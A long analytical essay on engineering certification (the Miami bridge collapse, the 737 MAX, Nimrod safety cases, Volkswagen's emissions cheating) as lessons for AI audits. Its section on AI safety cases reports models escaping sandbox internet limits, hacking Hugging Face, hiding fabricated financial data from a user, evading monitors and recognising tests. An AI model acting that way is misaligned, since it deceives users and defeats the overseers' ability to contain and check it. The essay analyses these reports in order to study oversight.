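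FIGG replied the next day that it did not see the cracks as a safety issue, and repeated this several times before the collapse. It recommended tightening the rods again, reasoning that the cracks had been smaller when the rods were tight. The firm that was to do the work told MCM that the engineer needed to analyse the bridge first. MCM replied by passing on FIGG's assurance that the bridge was safe.

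On the morning of 15 March, FIGG's lead engineer inspected the cracks. According to the inspectors' minutes, he told a meeting that they looked "more significant in person than on the photographs", but again said there was no safety concern. Bolton, Perez learned there that a crew was about to tighten the rods. By its own account, it asked for a written plan and for an independent review before the remedial work began. FIGG's engineer later said he had not regarded the tightening as a change to the design, because it returned the bridge to an earlier condition, so nobody reviewed it. The British rules normally put temporary works above a public road in category 2 or 3, which would have required a check by a separate team.

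The crew tightened the two rods in steps towards 280,000 pounds each. A Bolton, Perez employee watching the cracks in member 11 did not see them grow. The span fell at 1:46 p.m., immediately after the tightening.

Six of the eight lanes below were open. The state had closed the whole road five days earlier for the move and could have done so again. The Florida Department of Transportation had full authority over the road, and state rules allowed FIGG's lead engineer to order a closure. The NTSB also faulted MCM, the university and Bolton, Perez for not stopping work and acting to close the road. The other parties all relied on assurances from FIGG, the firm whose calculations were wrong, and nobody had asked another engineer for a second opinion.

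### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB named FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause and the inadequate peer review as a contributing cause. It issued 11 recommendations. AASHTO Journal's *NTSB*, a news report from the association of state highway officials, lists five for Florida's transport department, three for the association, which publishes the national design code, and one for the Federal Highway Administration. The other two went to FIGG.

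The NTSB wanted reviewers to check joints and construction stages in every independent design review. It also asked for clearer guidance on calculating the forces at a joint and on designing concrete bridges that stay up when one part fails. It wanted Florida to supervise complex bridges more closely and to stress in its procedures that serious cracking may require closing the bridge and the road below. The Miami radio station WLRN reported this last recommendation in *After FIU Bridge Collapse, Feds Say FDOT Needs To Close Roads* (2019).

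The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot impose them. Naming the joints and stages in the rules would make it harder for reviewers to leave them out, but they would still need enough time and money to analyse them. After the collapse, Florida did not evaluate the university's performance and let it keep its certification to run federally funded projects while the investigation continued.

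## Aircraft: certification before flight and the Boeing 737 MAX

Louis Berger was a separate company from the designer it checked, but when the United States certifies an airliner, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking, under authority from the government. Advocates of AI audits still treat aviation as a model, partly because airliners rarely crash.

### From application to certificate

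The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aircraft in the United States. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases, starting when the maker applies and briefs the agency on the design. The FAA then sets the certification basis, which is the rules that the aircraft must meet. If the existing rules do not cover a feature, the agency adds special conditions. It can also grant an exemption, or accept an unusual feature that gives equivalent safety.

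Next the maker writes a certification plan for each regulation, saying whether it will show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA evaluates the plans before the evidence comes in, much as British road authorities approve a bridge designer's methods in advance. The maker then builds prototypes, and the FAA carries out "conformity inspections" to confirm that they match the design, because testing an aircraft that differs from its drawings would reveal little about the design. After ground and flight tests, and once the FAA has verified that the aircraft satisfies every requirement, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

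To fly, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate as well as a type certificate for its design, according to GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*, a textbook extract. The factory needs a production certificate, which the FAA grants after auditing the factory's quality system. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a manufacturer that holds one can obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds "without further showing". Aviation therefore has separate approvals for the design, the factory and the individual aircraft, whereas a kettle's safety certificate usually covers only the model.

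After an aircraft is delivered, makers and airlines must report certain failures and defects, and the FAA can order owners to inspect it, repair it or stop flying it.

### Classes of failure and the one-in-a-billion rule

Most of the safety argument for an airliner's systems starts from a hazard analysis. Engineers list what each system does, ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and classify each failure by its effect. The class determines how rare the failure has to be. The table gives the limits from the FAA's guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A fifth class, for failures that do not affect safety, has no limit.

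| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, discomfort or much more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
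| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA explains as not expected to happen during the operational life of all aircraft of that type. Designers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and ensure that such a failure would not be catastrophic. They usually do this by installing backups.

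The FAA shows how the arithmetic works for a catastrophe that needs two failures, one of which can stay hidden. If regular checks keep the chance that the hidden failure is present down to 1 in 1,000, the other part may fail no more than once in a million hours:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if the failures are independent, so makers also have to look for shared causes, such as an installation mistake that damages two adjacent systems.

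British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde and the rules that followed. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to faults in aircraft systems, which gave one per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them. The result rests on rough guesses, and the FAA does not treat it as a target for the accident rate. It also warns that a calculated probability below one in a billion is not sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

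The requirement is not excessive, though. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that, even if a critical system met the limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft has many critical systems.

### Why tests alone cannot show it

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it does run that long without failing, the 95 per cent upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

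e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. Lowering that bound to one per billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would take 3,400 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the same point by calculating how long a tester would wait for one failure. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is about ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the average wait would still be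 114 years, and one failure would give only a crude estimate of the rate.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for some period without failing, should give even odds that it will run for that long again without failing. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, this observer would have to watch a billion hours. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds on a million must have put the odds close to even before the test began, so most of the confidence has to come from somewhere other than the test.

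Finding and fixing faults does not close the gap either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures in a command and control system as its engineers debugged it. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are removed early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault. Butler and Finelli extended the trends in six experimental programs and calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed from each would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

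Boiler inspectors had an easier task than software testers. Metal responds to pressure in a regular way, so inspectors could learn something about the safety margin in normal use by testing a boiler at one and a half times its working pressure. A program can work on millions of inputs and fail on one combination that looks much like the rest, so testers cannot prove a margin by putting it under heavier stress.

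Backups also help less with software than with hardware, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, while two pumps usually wear out at different times. Some engineers have had separate teams write their own versions of the same program. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed, this improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team.

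### Checking how the maker designed it

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing can be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can list all their possible states. Manufacturers instead use development assurance, in which they write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The work has to be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm, so the hazard class affects the depth of checking as well as the allowed failure rate. For software, manufacturers follow the industry standard DO-178.

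Kierans and colleagues recommend this standard as a model for AI because it requires makers to document the software throughout its life, which lets authorities audit it. They add that the requirements helped innovation by making liability more predictable. The comparison is limited because an engineer can trace a piece of flight software back to the requirement it serves, whereas an AI model's weights come from training, and no written requirement explains the value of any particular weight.

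The drafters of the aviation software standard had conceded that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators asked for a very low failure rate, admitted that nobody could prove it, and then accepted inadequate evidence. They also calculated how little a good record proves. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer has no other information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1-in-12 chance that the next product falls short.

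In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but these leave doubt about whether the simulation is accurate and can detect a wrong answer. They reported that others had used their argument to defend current practice, reasoning that regulators could hardly demand a proof that nobody can supply. They disagreed, arguing that regulators should state how uncertain they are and let society decide whether the risk is acceptable.

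The defenders have the stronger case on results, since software-controlled airliners have flown for decades with few accidents. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products prove extremely reliable in use, but they argue that nobody can know this about a particular new product beforehand, and that argument is hard to fault. They recommend keeping designs simple and separating safety functions from everything else, so that less depends on software that nobody can fully test. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler also favour designing a system from the start so that analysts can verify it.

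### MCAS and two crashes

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. Because the MAX was a modified version of the 737 Next Generation, the FAA amended that aircraft's type certificate. An amendment usually takes three to five years, and certifying a new type takes five to nine. Small changes to a trusted design are normally good practice, and Littlewood and Strigini count them among the best sources of confidence. But they warn that reinforcing one part of a structure can shift strain to a part that was not designed to take it.

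The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. As a side effect, when the nose was high, the engines' housings produced extra lift that tended to push it higher still, and the pilot's control column felt lighter than the rules allowed. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which, without any command from the pilots, tilted the small wing at the tail to push the nose down.

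In the original design, MCAS worked only in steep, high-speed turns. Two kinds of sensor had to agree before it acted, one measuring the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the other measuring the force of the turn. MCAS could then move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and dropped the requirement for a high turning force, which does not occur in slow flight. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

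Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure, which made a single sensor acceptable. A catastrophic classification would have ruled that out. Boeing's classification depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor that moved the tail. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to count on such a quick reaction. But in a Boeing simulator session in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to the US House transportation committee's September 2020 report on the MAX.

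Boeing also had a commercial reason to treat MCAS as a small change. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could move to the MAX without simulator training, and it would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required that training. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157. In both cases a faulty reading from one sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. It also set off several alarms, including a violent shaking of the control column that normally warns of a stall. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted MCAS activation had not included these alarms, so they measured how pilots respond to a simpler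 emergency than the real one.

Indonesian investigators also found mistakes in maintenance and in the crew's handling of the Lion Air flight, so Boeing's design was not the only cause. But the Ethiopian pilots switched off the tail motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, and then could not move the tail back by hand.

The checks on aircraft in service failed between the two crashes. After the first, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Other countries grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019.

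### The maker's employees as the regulator's checkers

American law lets the FAA delegate some of its work to qualified people or organisations outside the agency. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a manufacturer sets up and pays a unit of its own employees to check compliance on the FAA's behalf.

The case for delegation is that the engineers who know a new flight-control system best are usually those who built it or their colleagues, and a government agency would struggle to hire as many. The FAA has a little over 1,300 certification staff to cover nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers, as well as imported ones. It has delegated work since the 1920s and argues that the practice multiplies the expertise available. European regulators have similar programmes, and Congress has repeatedly told the FAA to delegate more. Delegation can also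 free the agency's specialists to concentrate on whatever is new and dangerous. The FAA says it has never let companies certify their own aircraft and remains directly involved with novel features.

MCAS was a novel feature, which makes it a fair test of that claim. The FAA reports that its scientists, engineers and test pilots tested MCAS in flight before approving the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification and concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and been too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Boeing's documents described MCAS in fragments and contained no evaluation of it as a complete function. Both accounts could be true, since a test flight with working sensors would not show how MCAS behaves when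 a sensor is wrong.

The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members, which weakens the argument from expertise. An employee who understands a system well may still hesitate to report a problem that would delay the company's most important product. The House committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. Brundage and colleagues have this kind of conflict in mind when they reject AI companies "checking their own homework".

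Replacing the company's employees with government staff would not have solved everything. The committee's majority, which wrote the report, found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. It blamed the crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. In January 2020, another committee, appointed by the transport secretary, had judged the certification system effective, supported delegation, and doubted that treating the MAX as an entirely new type would have produced a safer aircraft.

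### The 2020 law and delegation since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared a redesigned MAX, whose MCAS compares both sensors, to fly again. The law kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must now review assumptions about pilot behaviour before delegating any finding that depends on them.

The FAA's 2024 guidance reflects this concern. Under it, manufacturers should document pilots' response times and verify that the crew will notice a warning and can act on it in time. They should also consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and change the system if the crew might not cope. But the FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. Once analysts judge that a warning is recognisable and the response is not too demanding, they may assume the crew will carry it out. If that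 judgement is wrong, they could still classify a dangerous failure as less severe than it is.

In September 2022 the FAA began requiring companies with delegated authority to investigate any interference with their unit members and report the results. Members can now speak to FAA officials at any time. The 2020 law also set up a panel of 24 experts to review Boeing's safety culture, which made 53 recommendations in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its unit to better protect members, but that managers could still retaliate through pay.

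A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because factory workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The design was sound. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of that work, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA had also renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years from June 2025, so the company's employees still check designs for the government in 2026.

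### Two readings of the record

Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American airliner on a passenger flight killed more than one person. Supporters of certification can reasonably argue that this record shows the system works, despite two crashes of one type, and that delegation was part of the system throughout. But aviation has many other safeguards, so the record cannot show how much certification contributed.

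Critics can point out that a catastrophic failure is supposed never to happen in the life of an aircraft type, yet the MAX had two in less than two years of service, when fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying. The limit of one in a billion gave no protection because Boeing had classified the failure as less than catastrophic, so the limit did not apply. A regulator could have repeated every later calculation without finding that mistake. On this reading, the reliability of certification depends on how well people judge the severity of a failure.

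The two readings are compatible. The MAX is weak evidence against delegation in general, since delegated checkers also helped to certify thousands of aircraft that flew safely. It is much better evidence against letting a manufacturer classify how severe a failure is when a milder classification would save it money. Foreign regulators, which had largely relied on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft, also became less willing to do so. The European Union's agency carried out its own review of the redesigned MAX and did not clear it to fly until January 2021, two months after the FAA.

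## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed a fatal fault

Boeing certified the 737 MAX under rules set by the FAA. In several British industries, operators of dangerous systems must also write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Some AI researchers want developers to write safety cases for frontier models, and OpenAI began to do so in 2026. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, shows how the method can fail.

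### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a top claim, which rests on narrower sub-claims. The author gives evidence for each sub-claim and states the assumptions that connect the evidence to it. For example, a kettle maker might claim that boiling its kettle dry will start no more than two fires a year among a million kettles in homes (these figures are invented).

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
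|---|---|---|
| A switch cuts the power when the kettle runs dry | 1,000 dry runs without a failure | Old switches work as well as new ones |
| If the switch fails, a fuse cuts the power | 1,000 runs with the switch disabled, without a failure | Old fuses work as well as new ones |
| The switch and the fuse fail independently | They are separate parts, made in different factories | Nothing in a kitchen damages both |

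If owners boil one kettle in ten dry each year, that makes 100,000 dry runs. As in the aircraft calculation, a thousand tests without a failure show only that a device fails fewer than about 3 times in 1,000. With the switch alone, there could be 300 fires a year. With the fuse as well, the figure is:

100,000 × 3/1,000 × 3/1,000 = 0.9 fires a year

The claim holds if the assumptions are true. But limescale might damage both devices in an old kettle, and the maker tested only new kettles. A critic who reads the last column can see the gap, and the maker must then test old kettles or make a weaker claim.

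Under a checklist, a regulator would require every maker to boil a new kettle dry a set number of times, and this kettle would pass. Checklists are useful because any inspector can apply one and get the same answer, as with the boiler code. Kelly (2011), a safety engineer at the University of York, objects that the reasons behind prescribed requirements are often lost and that developers know more about their products than regulators do. A safety case makes the developer explain why the evidence is enough, which is useful when nobody has written tests for a new product. But the reader then has to judge the argument, which can be bad even if the document is long.

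Safety cases developed in Britain's nuclear industry. The offshore oil industry adopted them after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988 and Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation. In September 2002, new regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft.

### Fuel beside a hot pipe

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

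Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the summary of Haddon-Cave's report, which traces the fire to design flaws from three different decades. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a hot-air duct in a bay beside a fuel tank. British Aerospace connected another system to the duct in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. After these changes, fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave thought it most likely that fuel had overflowed during refuelling, collected in the bay and ignited on the duct. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression.

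Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it, so investigators worked from photographs and recording equipment. BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is fair about the exact source of the fuel, but British and American accident investigators supported the main conclusions, and fuel beside a hot duct was dangerous whichever part had leaked.

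### Four years of work on the safety case

Work on the Nimrod safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team that looked after the Nimrod carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

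BAE Systems listed the fatal hazard as H73 but never assessed it properly. When the company handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". H73 was both. For many of these hazards, the company had only recommended further work. According to Haddon-Cave, it deliberately did not tell its customer how much work remained, and gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had finished.

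QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading the reports, but it signed off the work without reading any of them. Before that, it had sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical meeting and asked no intelligent questions. Like the bridge reviewer in Miami, QinetiQ was a separate company whose signature gave others false confidence.

The Ministry of Defence team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, and it did not read the reports carefully either. When it dealt with the outstanding hazards, it classed H73 as "Tolerable". That label removed the reason to look further, as Boeing's mild classification of MCAS did. The team had also received a warning in November 2004, four months before it finished the safety case, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

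Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight, but the people involved only had to finish assessing a hazard that was already on their list.

### Why nobody looked harder

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, and the RAF had used the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s. The Nimrod had therefore been exposed to the most likely cause of the fire for far less than 30 years.

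People who already believed the Nimrod was safe treated its safety case as paperwork. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that military safety cases were generally written to show that a platform was safe, not to find what might make it unsafe. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and some were long mainly to justify the consultants' invoices. Auditors checked compliance with the process and paid little attention to the content. The engineers and crews who worked on the Nimrod had no part in its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

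He also warned about Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing a safety case as a diagram that links claims to evidence. Some of the diagrams he saw were yards long. A diagram can make an argument easier to follow, but a large, complex one can also persuade people that somebody has thought everything through.

The same faults appeared in the rail industry. Lord Cullen also led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, where witnesses complained that outside consultants wrote the safety cases and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". Finding these faults in two industries suggests a weakness in how organisations use safety cases, beyond the failings of one manufacturer.

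Cost cuts and reorganisation made the problem worse. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, describes a goal of cutting the military logistics organisation's costs by 20 per cent between 2000 and 2005/06. In 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet had warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the fleet's safety, but officials dismissed the team's concerns as "crew-room level" comment. The leader of the Nimrod team told the review that he sometimes felt "abandoned" by his superiors. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the team's failures, but he did not excuse them.

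### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that writers would start from the dangers. Engineers at York had persuaded him that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, because no system is absolutely safe. The armed forces and their regulator would themselves write one concise case for each type of aircraft and keep it up to date, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also called for an independent authority to control military airworthiness.

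Haddon-Cave's advice to stop paying outsiders to write safety cases is compatible with the argument for third-party checks. He objected to outsiders writing the argument when they knew little about the aircraft. Checking it independently is a different job, and he also criticised QinetiQ for not doing that job. His findings support having insiders write the safety case and someone with real independence challenge it.

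Regulators have taken up his criticisms. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, uses the Nimrod as the example in its chapter on common pitfalls, and the guide for inspectors at ONR, the nuclear regulator, lists the review's findings in an appendix. But Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, still finds confirmation bias, safety cases written after the design is complete, and paperwork for its own sake. He expects more from a better process, in which writers look for ways the system may be unsafe, than from new kinds of diagram.

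There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. *Safety Cases*, a 2020 paper by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, examines which research methods could measure whether they work. The loss of one Nimrod cannot show whether safety cases work, just as the Miami collapse could not show whether design checks do.

### Safety cases for training AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release. The explanation had to concern outcomes, so it was not enough for a developer to show that it had run certain tests or followed a standard. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic planned in its May 2025 policy to make an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable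 levels.

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got round limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and would keep its largest planned run on hold while it assessed its models' behaviour and its safeguards.

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces whatever scores well. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover internal use or release of models. OpenAI wrote that its documentation should ideally reach the level of safety cases, but called these an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. It did not require training to stop without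 a safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

The top claim for a training run might be that continuing it in a particular computing environment, with particular monitors, poses no unacceptable risk. The guidelines suggest three sub-claims.

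To support the claim that the model does not try to do harm, OpenAI proposes reviewing training data, penalising models that cheat and setting test results that would block a run. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that OpenAI engaged in November, is examining a narrower version of this claim. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded subversion (covertly working against the developer), whether demanding tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Good test results are weaker evidence if a model recognises the test, so the guidelines would also include tracking whether models do so.

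Some evidence counts against the claim. In September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour, and in one of them a model had left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* includes OpenAI's caution that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Later that month the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its authority.

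**The model could not get out if it tried.** This claim is easier to test, because engineers can have attackers try to escape and see whether they succeed. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack the sandboxes, the closed environments in which it trains models, and it has cut the training clusters off from the internet. It did so after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. The attacking models then found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

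OpenAI wants a live monitoring system that can alert staff and pause a run automatically. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

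OpenAI's safety case relies on several layers, so that if one fails another can prevent the harm. Their protection multiplies only if they fail independently. But a highly capable model could use the same ability to pass the behaviour tests, escape the sandbox and hide its actions from the monitors. An argument for safe training therefore needs separate evidence that one ability would not break every layer at once.

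### Whether anyone can make the argument

The most serious objection is that there is no accepted theory of why a trained model is safe. Engineers can calculate the stress in a boiler wall, but no formula predicts from a model's training what it will do in a new situation. OpenAI conceded in a September essay that models can fail to carry the values they learned in training into new situations, and that "it can be hard for us to be sure how they will act". The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the September guidelines but thought that following all of them would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also distrusted their reliance on lists of known risks, which can leave out a danger nobody has thought of.

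Supporters can reply that a safety case exposes the missing theory, because the developer has to write down why its tests justify confidence in untested situations, and readers can see if it gives no reason. The developer could also base its argument on containment, where the evidence is better. OpenAI largely does this during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

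The reply is right up to a point, but the Nimrod's safety case also had such a gap. BAE Systems had marked hazard H73 as open, and the people with the power to act did not read the reports carefully or did not want to know. Exposing a gap helps only if a competent reader looks for it and can stop the work. At OpenAI, company leaders approve training, and the internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review their decisions. Containment also protects less after release, when a model needs access to the outside world to be useful. The argument must then rely more on the sub-claim about the model's own behaviour, which has the least theory behind it.

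## Volkswagen's diesel cars: a product that recognised the test

Most evidence about how an AI model will behave comes from tests, and a test is informative only if the product behaves the same way afterwards. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only while the test lasted. AI models can now often detect tests too, although nobody programmed them to do so.

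### The laboratory test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog and make asthma worse. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement from California's air regulator, explains that a carmaker must certify to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that its cars meet the emission limits, and that every car on sale in the United States needs an EPA certificate. The maker runs the tests at its own expense, and the EPA repeats some of them. The agency could therefore block a sale, but it relied largely on the maker's results.

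The test takes place indoors, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments sample the exhaust. The fixed pattern lets the EPA compare cars fairly and repeat a result, but it also lets the maker know exactly what the car will detect during a test.

The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A car being tested runs on rollers, so the driver has little reason to steer. Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration, a set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. In normal driving the cars used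 settings that cleaned the exhaust much less. Full cleaning requires bursts of extra fuel in one type of system, and in another it uses up a urea solution that the owner has to refill. Such software is a "defeat device" under American law, which bans it.

### Measurements on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, asked West Virginia University to measure what European-style diesels emitted on American roads. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the university's engineers, recalls that the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. He also says luck played a major role.

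*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports emissions tests on three diesel cars. The researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five Californian routes, which covered motorways, cities and hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through the standard laboratory cycle. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

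| Car | Laboratory cycle | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, about a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times over it on the hilly route |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The obvious innocent explanations did not fit, because the engines were already warm on the road, when exhaust treatment normally works better, and a scan of each car had found no faults. The engineers did not name the makers and confined their conclusions to these three cars. Road measurements alone could not show why the gap existed, and a badly designed control system could also have produced it. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later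 identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

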